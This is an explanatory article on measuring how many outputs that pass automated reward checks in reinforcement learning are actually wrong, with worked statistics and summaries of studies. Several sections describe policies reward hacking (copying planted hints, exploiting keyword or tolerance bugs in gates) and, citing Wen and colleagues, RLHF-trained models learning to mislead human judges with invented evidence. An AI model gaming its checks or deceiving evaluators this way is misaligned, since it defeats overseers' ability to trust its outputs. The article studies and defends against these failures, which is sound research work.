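# Estimating how many outputs that pass an automated check in training are actually bad

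## What number is being estimated?

In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, and the training procedure makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more frequent. Developers use this method to improve large language models' mathematical reasoning and programming, and often a program does the scoring instead of a person. The program compares a final answer with an answer key, runs code against tests, or uses a second language model to judge the output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the usual name for this arrangement, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), to the Tülu 3 training recipe, and its popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

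The model under training is the *policy*. For any prompt, it assigns a probability to each possible output, and training changes those probabilities. The *gate* is the automated check that determines whether an output earns reward. Any output the gate accepts is a *pass*. Gates accept some bad outputs, and the *bad share* is the fraction of passes that are bad.

Suppose a task asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The gate runs three unit tests, which check that the function returns 2 for [1, 2, 3], 5 for [5], and 6 for [1, 4, 6, 8, 9]. At one training step the policy writes eight programs, and three pass. Under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, the trainer gives each program a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure, subtracts the group's average, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Each pass then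 scores about +1.29 and each failure about −0.77. The update makes the passing programs more probable and the failing ones less probable, and the policy samples from these new probabilities at the next step.

Now suppose that one of the three passing programs returns the middle element without sorting the list first. It gives the wrong result for 3, 1, 2, but every list in the tests is already in order, so the program passes and scores +1.29 like the two correct ones. The policy becomes more likely to leave out the sort. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) state in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that, in general, expected reward equals the probability that the gate accepts an output, whatever fraction of the accepted outputs is correct.

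### Good or bad, pass or fail

Suppose that a careful examiner goes through 1,000 of the policy's programs for this task and finds 600 good and 400 bad. Set against the gate's decisions, they fall into four cells:

| | Gate passes it | Gate fails it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Bad | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| Total | 590 | 410 | 1,000 |

The 30 good programs that failed might have hit a time limit on an overloaded machine. The 20 bad programs that passed forgot to sort or made similar mistakes. Those 20 programs are the numerator of three different quantities. Dividing by the 400 bad programs gives the *miss rate*, m = P(pass given bad) = 5%. Dividing by the 590 passes gives the bad share, q = P(bad given pass) = 3.4%. Dividing by all 1,000 outputs gives the joint probability that an output is bad and passes, which is 2%.

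The formula that links them needs two more symbols. Let b be the share of all outputs that are bad (here 0.4) and s the share of good outputs that pass (here 0.95). A fraction bm of all outputs is bad and passes, and a fraction (1 − b)s is good and passes. Every pass belongs to one of those two groups, so

q = bm / (bm + (1 − b)s).

In terms of odds, the same relation is q/(1 − q) = b/(1 − b) × m/s. The odds that a passing output is bad equal the odds that any output is bad, multiplied by the ratio of the gate's pass rate on bad outputs to its pass rate on good ones.

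A gate can also return no verdict. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four checkers of mathematical answers on rewrites of correct answers, each equivalent to the original by construction. One checker accepted 87.3% of the rewrites and crashed on the rest. Its s is therefore 100% if crashes are excluded and 87.3% if they count as failures. Where a crash earns no reward, it should count as a failure, so 87.3% is the value to use in the formula.

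### Why the miss rate does not fix the bad share

| Share of outputs that are bad (b) | Miss rate (m) | Share of good outputs that pass (s) | Bad and passing, of all outputs | Bad share of passes (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 4.5% | 32% |

Three of the four rows use the same gate, with a 5% miss rate, but the share of rewarded outputs that are bad ranges from 0.6% to 32% across them. The last row describes a policy facing problems it can rarely solve, so good outputs are scarce and the few bad ones that pass make up about a third of everything rewarded. A gate that passes half of all bad outputs produces a much smaller bad share than this when only one output in ten is bad.

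The bad share depends on b, as an experiment in Ray's *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) shows. Ray ran a deliberately buggy code gate on 20 candidate programs, 16 wrong and 4 right, and it accepted all 20. The miss rate is 100%, and the bad share is 80% only because Ray chose a mixture in which 80% of the programs were wrong. A policy that wrote a wrong program one time in ten would have a bad share of 10% under the same gate. In a real run, b changes as the policy learns, and m usually changes too, because the policy starts making different mistakes.

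The bad share also depends on s. If the gate in the median example rejected 40% of good programs instead of 5%, the bad share would rise from 3.4% to 5.3%, even though the same number of bad programs would pass. Moya and colleagues set s to 1 in their analysis, which simplifies the algebra and is reasonable for a gate that rejects almost nothing correct, but is a poor assumption for many answer matchers.

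It is useful to track both the bad share, which is the fraction of passes that are bad, and the joint probability that an output passes and is bad, because the bad share can fall while the joint probability grows. For example, if the gate passes 40% of outputs at one point in training and 10% of those passes are bad, then 4% of all outputs are bad passes. If the gate later passes 80% of outputs and 8% of those passes are bad, the bad share has fallen, but bad passes now make up 6.4% of all outputs. Anyone who knows the bad share can compute the joint probability by multiplying it by the pass rate, which is already in the training log.

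### What an audit of passes cannot supply

An output's *gold label* is the most trustworthy verdict available on it, usually from a careful expert or an exhaustive check. An *audit* gives gold labels to a sample of outputs drawn by a known random rule. If the sample is drawn from outputs that passed the check, the fraction labeled bad estimates q directly, without requiring b, m or s.

Such an audit does not yield the miss rate. The denominator of m is all bad outputs, and most of those are normally in the fail column, where nobody has looked. Write p for the pass rate and r for the share of rejected outputs that are bad. Then

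m = pq / (pq + (1 − p)r),

and only an audit of rejections supplies r. In the median example p is 0.59 and pq is 0.02. Since r cannot exceed 1, the miss rate must be at least 0.02/0.43, or 4.7%. There is no useful upper limit: if every rejected program had been good, the miss rate would be 100%.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. The simulation study *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* uses the blood test for prostate cancer as its example. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose reading is above a threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, so little is known about cancer in the men below it. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a review of such biases, confirming only the positive results makes a test look better than it is at detecting disease and worse than it is at identifying healthy people. For the gate,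 a miss rate computed from audited passes alone is 100%, because every bad output in the sample is one that passed.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) audit rejections during training. They send a random fraction of the answers that a rule-based checker has rejected to a small language model for a second opinion. They scale up the number of reversals to cover all rejections, then divide by the scaled reversals plus the passes. This estimates 1 − s, the share of right answers that the checker rejects, and the training update uses it as a correction. The calculation counts every pass as right because Cai and colleagues assume that the checker never accepts a wrong answer. If some passes are bad, the denominator is too large and the estimate of 1 − s is too low.

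### Two meanings of "false positive"

Whether an error is a false positive or a false negative depends on what the test is looking for. In the RLVR literature, the verifier looks for correct answers, so a positive result means the answer was accepted. Gupta and Joshi, Ray, and Cai and colleagues all call an accepted wrong answer a false positive and a rejected right answer a false negative. Programmers used the terms this way before RLVR had a name. For example, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes a system that writes programs for contests, calls incorrect submissions that the tests mark as correct "false positives".

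A positive result from a safety classifier means that it flagged the content as unsafe. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that screen content, defines the false-positive rate as the proportion of safe content classified as unsafe and the false-negative rate as the proportion of unsafe content classified as safe. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a convening at Columbia, uses the terms the same way for filters on model outputs.

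| What happened | Papers on verifiable rewards | Papers on safety classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| The output is bad and the gate passes it | false positive | false negative |
| The output is good and the gate rejects it | false negative | false positive |

The miss rate is therefore a verifier's false-positive rate but a safety classifier's false-negative rate. This difference can mislead readers when a developer uses a safety classifier as the gate. If the classifier's published false-positive rate is 2%, for example, the gate rejects 2% of good outputs, but a reader could mistake that figure for the miss rate.

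Papers that use the same term may still divide by different totals. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies gates that are language models grading answers against a rubric, a list of separate criteria. It compares candidate graders with a panel of three stronger models and reports agreement, false positives and false negatives. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on medical questions, the figures are 61.9%, 37.1% and 1.0%. They add up to 100%, as they do for every grader listed, so the "false-positive rate" of 37.1% is a share of all judgements. The miss rate (the share of bad outputs that pass) and the bad share (the share of passing outputs that are bad) are both higher than 37.1%, but neither can be calculated from the three figures. Ray uses "false-positive rate" only for the fraction of incorrect outputs accepted, and calls the share of all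 outputs that are both incorrect and accepted the "exploit rate".

The same confusion affects the best-known figure for right answers that a checker rejects. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, had a model write four answers to each of more than 250,000 math problems and ran Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, on the results. They kept the 226,000 answers that were in the required format but that the checker marked wrong, and asked two other language models to judge them again. They counted an answer as right if both models did, which gave 87,000 right answers, or 38.5% of these rejected answers. A manual review of 200 of the 87,000 found one mistake. The most common causes of the wrong rejections were natural language in the answer or the key, then formatting and notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

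The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were right, P(good given fail). In the median example, the same measure is 30 of 410 rejected programs, or 7.3%, while the false-negative rate is 30 of 600 good programs, or 5%. In their abstract, Xu and colleagues apply the 38.5% to all "model-generated responses". Cai and colleagues describe it correctly in their text but call it a false-negative rate in a figure caption, and Xin, citing them, writes of "false-negative rates near 38%". Calculating the actual false-negative rate requires the number of right answers the checker accepted, and the re-judged set excludes those by design. If, for illustration, 700,000 of the roughly one million answers had been right and accepted, the false-negative rate would have been 87,000 of 787,000, or about 11%.

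### What counts as bad, and per what

All of these quantities depend on a decision about which outputs are bad. For a coding task, "bad" naturally means "wrong", but deciding what is wrong still requires a standard. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small model on basic Python tasks with about three original tests per task as the gate, then checked the programs that passed against a suite with about 105 extra tests per task. In the main model family, 2,821 programs that passed the gate failed the extra tests. An audit under written, human-adjudicated rules confirmed 47.57% of them as wrong, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. The confirmed shares in two other model families were 45.37% and 62.78%. Counting every failure on the larger suite as bad therefore gives roughly double the bad share that counting only confirmed bugs gives, because some of the failures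 are artifacts of the suites.

Gupta and Joshi observe that a designer who cares about valid reasoning should apply a stricter standard and count a correct answer reached through faulty steps as a bad pass.

*Cheating* usually means something narrower than *wrong*. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the policy must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that hits a target, and it can edit the file that tests the result. The paper defines reward hacking as passing the test without solving the task. On ordinary programming benchmarks it uses a narrower criterion and counts only programs that a monitoring model flags for copying values from the visible tests or returning hard-coded results meant to satisfy them. The median function that doesn't sort its input is wrong by any standard but would not count as a cheat under that criterion. In some runs, most bad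 passes may be innocent errors like this one. The largest group of wrong passes that Zhang examined contained 55 distinct programs, and none showed signs of hacking.

An output that passes can also be merely poor. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, even with a strong grader, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the model's answers from before that training. The trained model's answers were more complete according to the rubric but less accurate and less concise. Counting criteria credited in error would miss most of that decline.

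The figure also depends on whether outputs or prompts are counted. Among the rejections that Xu and colleagues re-judged, 38.5% of answers were right, but 42.1% of prompts had at least one right answer rejected. The gap widens over a training run, where the same prompts are used repeatedly. Right answers that the checker rejected reached about 20% of outputs per step, while the share of prompts affected at least once climbed to 46.7% for one model and 50.5% for another. That share grows with the number of samples even if the checker and the policy don't change. If 3.4% of passes are bad and the errors are independent, a prompt with eight passes has a 24% chance of at least one bad pass. With unit tests the errors generally aren't independent, because the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time, so the bad passes are concentrated on fewer prompts.

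A rubric checks each output against several criteria, so the bad share can be calculated over criteria instead of whole outputs. Mahmoud and colleagues do this with their "exploitation rate", the weighted fraction of newly credited criteria that their whole panel rejects. Newly credited criteria are those that the policy did not satisfy at the previous measurement. Converting this rate into a share of bad answers requires a rule for how many wrong credits make an answer bad. If each credit independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, 64% of answers that earn 20 credits contain at least one wrong credit.

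## Why can't a fixed test set or the reward curve supply it?

Developers can measure a gate's miss rate before training by running the gate on outputs with gold labels. One measurement isn't enough for the whole run, though, because the miss rate depends on the policy as well as the gate. A gate misses some kinds of bad output more often than others, and training changes how often the policy produces each kind.

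We can divide the bad programs in the median task into two types. Type A programs give wrong results even on sorted lists, so the three tests catch them all. Type B programs don't sort the list, so they all pass. For simplicity, we assume the gate passes all good programs.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good programs | 60% | 65% |
| Type A (the gate rejects all) | 39.6% | 5% |
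| Type B (the gate passes all) | 0.4% | 30% |
| Pass rate | 60.4% | 95% |
| Miss rate | 0.4/40 = 1% | 30/35 = 86% |
| Bad share of passes | 0.4/60.4 = 0.7% | 30/95 = 32% |

The tests were the same in both columns, and the gate accepted no type A programs and all type B programs throughout. The overall miss rate is the average of those two rates, weighted by each type's share of the policy's bad outputs, and type B's share rose from 1% to 86%.

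If a developer had labeled 1,000 bad programs from the untrained policy, about ten would be type B, and the developer would report a miss rate of 1%, which is correct for that policy. Putting 1% into the formula for the bad share after training, with b = 0.35 and s = 1, gives 0.5%, about a sixtieth of the true figure. Labeling more of the old programs doesn't help, because a larger sample only estimates the same 1% more precisely. A smaller sample may miss type B altogether, and with 300 bad programs from the untrained policy the chance of that is 5%.

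The reward curve can't supply the estimate either. It shows the pass rate climbing from 60.4% to 95%, as it would if every new pass were good. The share of good programs also rises by five points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would see improvement too.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

How much the miss rate changes depends on the kind of error the gate makes. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates random errors from systematic ones. A random error reverses the correct verdict with the same probability whatever the prompt or output. A gate with only random errors has the same miss rate for every policy, so a fixed test set measures it properly. A systematic error depends on what the output contains, and the policy can learn to produce more of whatever triggers it.

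Egashira and colleagues trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a computer can check these answers exactly, they could add a chosen error to an otherwise perfect gate and measure the true miss rate at every step, using the 256 outputs the policy had already generated for training. In one experiment, the gate accepted wrong answers within a set relative distance of the right one. The miss rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every output then earned the same reward, which left the training algorithm little to learn from, and true accuracy stalled below the level reached with an error-free gate.

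In another experiment, the gate accepted any output containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to start with it but still did mostly correct arithmetic, and accuracy leveled off. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write something resembling Python code and then state an arbitrary number as the program's output, and accuracy fell to nearly zero.

The gate's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes, and training could collapse even when the initial miss rate was very low. Egashira and colleagues also compared a gate that tolerated errors on both sides of the true answer with one whose tolerance was lopsided. The symmetric gate had a strictly higher error rate, yet it led only to a plateau, while the lopsided one led to collapse. A developer who chose between them by their scores on a fixed set would have picked the lopsided gate.

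In an example from Gupta and Joshi where nobody planted the errors, a verifier that judges answers without a reference solution missed 32% of wrong answers from a weak generator but 83% from a strong one. It rejected 0.6% of right answers on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest, so s also depends on the outputs and prompts the gate receives. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, describes a project in which one verifier's accuracy differed by eight points between recorded video of some tasks and model-generated video of the same tasks.

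Gupta and Joshi conclude that static audits may understate how often a policy produces errors it can exploit, but they note that nobody has measured this directly in reinforcement learning. Experiments with planted errors come close to doing so, though planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. A check with natural errors does not always get worse. Zhang found that the rate of rewarded wrong programs stayed flat when the check was an ordinary test suite that let some wrong programs pass.

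### When bad passes gain on good ones

A type B program earns the same reward as a good one, so the reward alone does not explain why type B grows 75-fold while good programs gain five points. Moya and colleagues work out when this can happen. They model training as gradient flow, in which the policy's parameters move continuously in the direction that raises expected reward fastest, with no sampling noise. They call a bad pass a "hack" and the bad share the "hacked share".

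Split the outputs into good passes, bad passes and rejected outputs. For each group, take the gradient of the logarithm of its total probability, which is the direction in parameter space that raises the group's probability fastest in proportional terms. Call these three vectors g (good passes), h (bad passes) and n (rejected outputs). Let z = ln(q/(1 − q)), the log odds that a pass is bad, which goes up and down with the bad share q. With p as the pass rate, the gradient of expected reward works out as

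p(1 − p)[(g − n) + q(h − g)].

It points from rejected outputs toward good passes, with a tilt toward bad passes that is proportional to the share they already hold. The log odds change at a rate equal to the dot product of h − g with this gradient:

dz/dt = p(1 − p)[(h − g)·(g − n) + q‖h − g‖²].

The bad share grows exactly when the sum in square brackets is positive.

Moya and colleagues call q‖h − g‖² *hack bias*. It is never negative, and it arises because bad passes influence the update in proportion to how common they are. They call (h − g)·(g − n) *correctness-to-hack leakage*. It is positive when the changes that turn rejected outputs into good passes also push the policy from good passes toward bad ones. For example, if most rejected median programs are long ones that contain a mistake, training favors shorter programs, and the shortest programs leave out the sort. Leakage can also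 be negative, in which case it works against the bias.

In the simplest possible policy, with one prompt, one output in each group and a separate parameter for each output, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2q. The bad share then grows only if bad passes already outnumber good ones, so a bad share of 0.7% would shrink. For a share that small to reach 32%, nearly all of the early growth has to come from leakage, through parameters that affect both good and bad outputs, because the hack bias is too weak at first. The bias adds to the growth once bad passes are common.

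Moya and colleagues tested the condition on a toy problem with eight prompts and 48 possible responses to each, small enough to compute every probability exactly. All runs began with a pass rate of two thirds. The design set leakage at −1 and hack bias at 4q at the start, so the bad share should grow initially only if it exceeds 25%. Expected reward rose in every run:

| Bad share at the start | Probability of a correct response |
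|---|---|
| 10% | rose throughout |
| 30% | rose, then fell |
| 50% | fell throughout |

All three reward curves rose, but only one of the three policies improved throughout. If p is the pass rate and q is the bad share of passes, correctness falls once p × dq/dt exceeds (1 − q) × dp/dt, when the shift toward bad passes outweighs the gain from accepting more outputs. The starting values of p and q don't determine whether or when this happens. Moya and colleagues held them fixed at two thirds and 30% and changed only the features of the rejected responses. Correctness fell early when leakage was +1, later when it was −1, and not at all in the plotted range when it was −3.

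The condition applies only to one moment in training. The three vectors and the bad share all change as the policy changes, so a bad share that is growing now may stop growing later.

### The same record with and without bad passes

Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only the training logs can be guaranteed to reveal how many of the outputs that pass the gate are bad. Their "record" of training includes every prompt, output and gate verdict, the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients at every step, and anything that can be calculated from these. It lacks only a source of information about correctness other than the gate.

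The median task shows how the proof works. All three test lists are already in order, so at least three specifications fit everything the gate has ever decided:

1. Lists always arrive sorted. Programs that sort and programs that don't are both right, and the bad share is 0.
2. Lists can arrive in any order, and the function should return the middle value by size. Programs that don't sort are wrong, and after training the bad share is 30/95, or 32%.
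3. Lists can arrive in any order, and the function should return whichever element is in the middle position. Programs that sort are wrong, and the bad share is 65/95, or 68%.

If the same training is run twice with the same random seed, once where specification 1 holds and once where specification 2 holds, both runs begin with the same policy, draw the same prompt and sample the same program. The gate doesn't depend on the specification, so it returns the same verdict in both runs, and they make the same update. This repeats at every step, so the two complete records are identical, and any alarm that goes off in one run goes off in the other. Averaged over random seeds, the alarm's detection rate when bad passes exist therefore equals its false-alarm rate when none do. A longer log from the same gate doesn't change this.

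Even if the developer knows that some passes are bad, the record alone can't identify which ones. Specifications 2 and 3 produce the same record but give opposite labels to every passing program. Any guess about a particular program is right under one specification and wrong under the other, so any way of guessing has at least a one-half chance of error under at least one of them. For the same reason, no adjustment to training based on the record alone can guarantee fewer bad passes without losing good ones. For example, an update that discourages leaving out the sort removes errors under specification 2 but correct programs under specification 3.

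This result concerns guarantees that hold under every specification compatible with the gate, so some monitors may still work on some tasks. Someone who knows what a median is can rule out specification 3, and a monitor that reads programs with that knowledge has information from outside the gate. The proof applies fully to signals that involve no knowledge of the task, such as the reward curve, the size of the gradient or the policy's distance from its starting point. Penalties that use such signals can limit how much a policy changes but cannot guarantee that it changes in the right direction, as Moya and colleagues show for three such penalties.

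A fixed test set contains outside information, because its gold labels rule out every specification that disagrees with them. The labels show which stored outputs are bad. They help with outputs that the policy starts producing later only to the extent that we can argue those outputs resemble the stored ones.

### Which results survive without the assumptions

The analysis assumes that the gate, the prompts and the meaning of "correct" stay fixed, that the gate never rejects a correct output, and that training follows gradient flow. If the gate does reject some correct outputs, the growth condition still holds among passes, with g describing only the correct outputs that pass. The impossibility results also still hold, because more specifications become compatible with the gate and the confusable ones remain among them. However, reducing bad passes while keeping the pass rate steady no longer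 guarantees that total correctness rises, since the model may also become less likely to produce correct outputs that the gate rejects.

The growth condition is exact only under gradient flow, which is an idealization. Practical training takes finite steps, estimates gradients from samples and uses optimizers that rescale them. In the toy problem, finite steps with exact gradients differed from the flow by only around 0.01 at the largest step size tested. The proof about detection doesn't need gradient flow, since it proceeds one training step at a time and works for any procedure whose only information about correctness comes from the gate.

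If developers add tests halfway through a run, the share of passing outputs that are bad can change immediately, even if the policy doesn't. The growth equations exclude this case.

### What audits add

Gold labels on current outputs supply the missing information, and Moya and colleagues tested how much difference they make in a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The prompt gives a table for replacing digits and a sequence of six digits, and the model must write out the 12-digit result. A correct answer has all 12 digits right, but the gate checks only the last two. Each prompt also contains a hint that ends in the right two digits but is wrong somewhere earlier, so the model can earn the reward by copying it. Moya and colleagues first trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that the gate rejects, then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning using GRPO,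 with 16 outputs in each round.

Under ordinary training, acceptance on test prompts rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The bad share, which is the fraction of accepted outputs that were wrong, rose from 56.2% to 97.8%. The miss rate calculated from the same figures, which is the fraction of wrong outputs that the gate accepted, rose from 56% to 99%, even though the gate checked the same two digits throughout.

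In the corrected runs, the trainer audited each accepted output with a known probability. It used the audited bad passes to estimate the direction in parameter space that makes bad passes more likely, then moved the parameters the opposite way. When it audited only a quarter of the passes, it gave each audited bad pass four times the weight to account for the unaudited ones. Before applying the correction, it projected out the part that would have slowed the growth in acceptance.

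| Training method | Share of passes audited | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | none | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Audit correction with projection | all | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Audit correction with projection | one quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Audit correction without projection | all | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Audit correction without projection | one quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% |

The figures are averages over five training seeds. Auditing a quarter of the passes took about 72 labels per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. The difference between 97.2% and 95.2% is about one standard deviation across seeds, so the experiment hardly distinguishes full from partial auditing. The projection, which the theory relies on, made no difference to the final result but sped up learning. After five rounds, correctness on the prompts used to follow progress was 85.0% with projection and 65.6%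 without.

The experimenters put the hack into both the prompts and the earlier training data, and a program supplied perfect labels at no cost. The experiment shows that a modest number of random audits can provide enough information to reverse a rise in the bad share. It does not show how well this works when bad passes are rare at the start or auditors make mistakes.

### People as the judge

An early measurement of a shifting miss rate involved human judges. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a policy more accurate or merely more convincing. RLHF usually trains a model to predict people's ratings and then uses its predictions as the reward.

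One task was answering questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. The policy, a version of LLaMA-2-7B, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the task-specific setting, the reward came from a model trained on people's evaluations of such arguments. In the general setting, it came from a model trained on ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. The other task was programming, with Deepseek-Coder-7B as the policy. Its reward came from an automated check made up of the two simplest unit tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues chose these tests because a pilot study had shown that people checking programs mostly write a few simple tests.

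After training, 35 experienced readers and 10 computing students judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per dataset, without knowing which model had produced them. The readers had three minutes per answer, the students had ten minutes per program, and both earned more money for correct judgments. Groups of three to five people with no time limit provided the gold labels for the reading questions, and an average of 34 unit tests per problem provided them for the programs.

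| Setting | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These are miss rates for the human judges. Wen and colleagues computed them only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase doesn't come from the trained model failing on different questions. Output accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings.

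The outputs had changed, and the judges hadn't become careless. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, and readers used their full three minutes in both cases. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, with more convincing invented evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests a judge wrote, whereas the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the resulting model misled people far less often.

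None of these judges supplied the reward during training. The policy learned to satisfy a stand-in for human judgment, and the effect carried over to real people. Glancing through some examples is therefore a risky way for a developer to check a run, because a quick check by a person can have the same weaknesses as the reward. An audit needs labels from a more careful process, like the one that produced this study's gold labels.

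Wen and colleagues worked with 7-billion-parameter models and one type of judge per task, and they did not test how the result changes with more skilled judges or more time. Later work, mostly on automated gates, qualifies the finding. Gupta and Joshi report that training suffers most from errors that a policy can learn to trigger, while random errors mostly slow it down and systematic errors beyond the policy's control either erode accuracy gradually or stay bounded. Egashira and colleagues planted errors that a policy could trigger, and the errors in Wen's study seem to have been triggerable too. Zhang's flat result would fit errors that the policy cannot trigger at will. Zhang also measured how often wrong programs got past the tests used for reward, whereas Wen measured how often they convinced a person.

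### What fixed test sets are still good for

Fixed test sets suit questions about the gate alone. If someone rewrites an answer matcher to accept more notations, running the old and new versions on the same stored outputs shows which verdicts changed. The policy can't have caused those changes because the outputs are the same. A rise in the pass rate during training could come from the gate or the policy, and this comparison, which software developers call a regression check, separates the two.

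A fixed test set can also expose a weakness in the gate before training begins. It works better for this purpose if it doesn't match the policy's natural mixture of outputs. In the median example, running the gate on 50 hand-written programs that forget to sort would reveal that it accepts all of them, even though such programs make up only 0.4% of the untrained policy's output. The developer could then add an unsorted list to the tests. Ray automates the search by generating many candidate answers, running a suspect gate and a stricter one on each, and recording where they disagree. Ray cautions that a false-positive rate of zero in such a test applies only to the generated cases, not to every answer a policy might give.

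Wan and colleagues point out that a verifier may only filter existing data or rank finished policies. In those cases no policy has been trained against the verifier, so its average error rate on a fixed set, split into wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, is a reasonable guide. For a verifier that supplies reward, they recommend reporting its error on outputs from both the first and the last checkpoint, labeled in the same way. A labeled set from the untrained policy provides only the first figure.

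## How are passes checked against gold labels?

After auditors label a random sample of passes, the estimated bad share is the number labeled bad divided by the sample size. The hard parts are drawing a sample that represents the passes that earned reward and getting labels that mean what the developer thinks they mean.

### Drawing the sample

Suppose a policy writes eight programs for each of 32 prompts at every step. A run of 1,000 steps produces 256,000 programs, and perhaps 150,000 of them pass. The developer first has to decide which passes to estimate the bad share for. These could be all 150,000, only those from the last 100 steps, or only those on one kind of prompt. A sample from the last 100 steps shows what the nearly finished policy does, but it leaves out bad passes that training rewarded earlier. A sample from the whole run averages over the steps, so a rise in the bad share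 near the end would barely show.

The developer also has to choose whether every output or every prompt counts equally. Weighting outputs equally matches training, where each pass earns its own reward, while weighting prompts equally shows how widespread the problem is. Among the suspicious programs that Zhang audited, 47.57% were wrong when every program counted equally and 80.8% when every task did. Choosing in advance stops the developer from computing both and reporting the more convenient one.

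The training code should log every pass along with its prompt, its training step, and the gate's version and verdict. If it keeps only the most recent passes, or the ones an engineer saved because they looked odd, the estimate applies only to those. The logged verdict must be the one that set the reward, since a rerun on a less busy machine can turn a timeout into a pass. Missing records also prevent later checks. Zhang did not keep the individual held-out outputs of the main model family, and so could not rescore them when testing whether a stricter scoring rule would change the results.

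The developer next draws the passes to label at random, because people who pick outputs by hand tend to pick strange ones, which usually overstates the bad share. Passes can have different chances of selection as long as the developer records those chances. Suppose the first half of the run holds 80,000 passes and the second half 70,000. The developer labels one pass in 1,000 from the first half and finds 2 bad ones among 80, then labels one in 100 from the second half and finds 105 bad ones among 700. Each bad pass found in the first half counts as 1,000 bad passes and each one in the second half as 100, so the estimate is 12,500 bad passes out of 150,000, or 8.3%. Pooling the labels without weights gives 107 out of 780, or 13.7%, which is too high because the sample contains too many passes from the second half.

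### Labeling it

Auditors need written rules before they see the outputs. For the median function, the rules might state whether a program must handle an empty list and whether it may reorder the caller's list. A developer who writes the rules afterwards can easily settle each doubtful case in whichever way suits the result. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to mark the first step of a solution that contained a major mistake, defined as a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. The rules also need a "cannot tell" option, because some task descriptions don't specify the right behavior.

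Auditors should not know where an output came from. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed code reviewers on how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed automated tests. For changes that restructure code without altering its behavior, 146 respondents rated an AI-written change lower than a human-written one, and 21 rated it higher. For added tests, 81 rated the AI-written change lower and 39 rated it higher. The survey measured stated attitudes rather than decisions about actual code, but an auditor who shared these attitudes would reject good AI outputs too often. In an audit of a training run, every output comes from the policy, so auditors should not see the training step or whether the output passed the automated check. An auditor who expects cheating late in training may find more of it there, and one who knows that an output passed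 may read it less carefully.

The developer should also mix in outputs known to be good, in the same format as the rest, and count how many the auditors call bad. Without this check, auditors who wrongly reject one good output in twenty could make a bad share of zero look like 5%. Mixing in known bad outputs likewise lets the developer estimate how many bad passes the auditors miss.

At least two people should label each output independently, and someone should then settle their disagreements. An early audit by Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind shows how much this matters. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems whose answers are all whole numbers, so a program can check the final answer exactly. For each of ten models, annotators looked for reasoning mistakes in 200 solutions with the right final answer, and more than one person labeled each solution. The share of these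 solutions with a mistake is the bad share under a stricter standard, which counts faulty reasoning as bad even when the final answer is right.

Among solutions with correct final answers, 14.0% of the best earlier model's contained a reasoning error, compared with 3.4% of the best new model's. The rate was 19.8% for a model trained only on whether its final answers were right and 11.4% for one trained to imitate solutions written by people, although the two models got nearly the same fraction of final answers wrong (23.5% and 22.3%). In one passing solution, the model correctly calculates that a man who changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings uses 12 masks in two days, but one of its steps reads "goes out 6 face masks every day".

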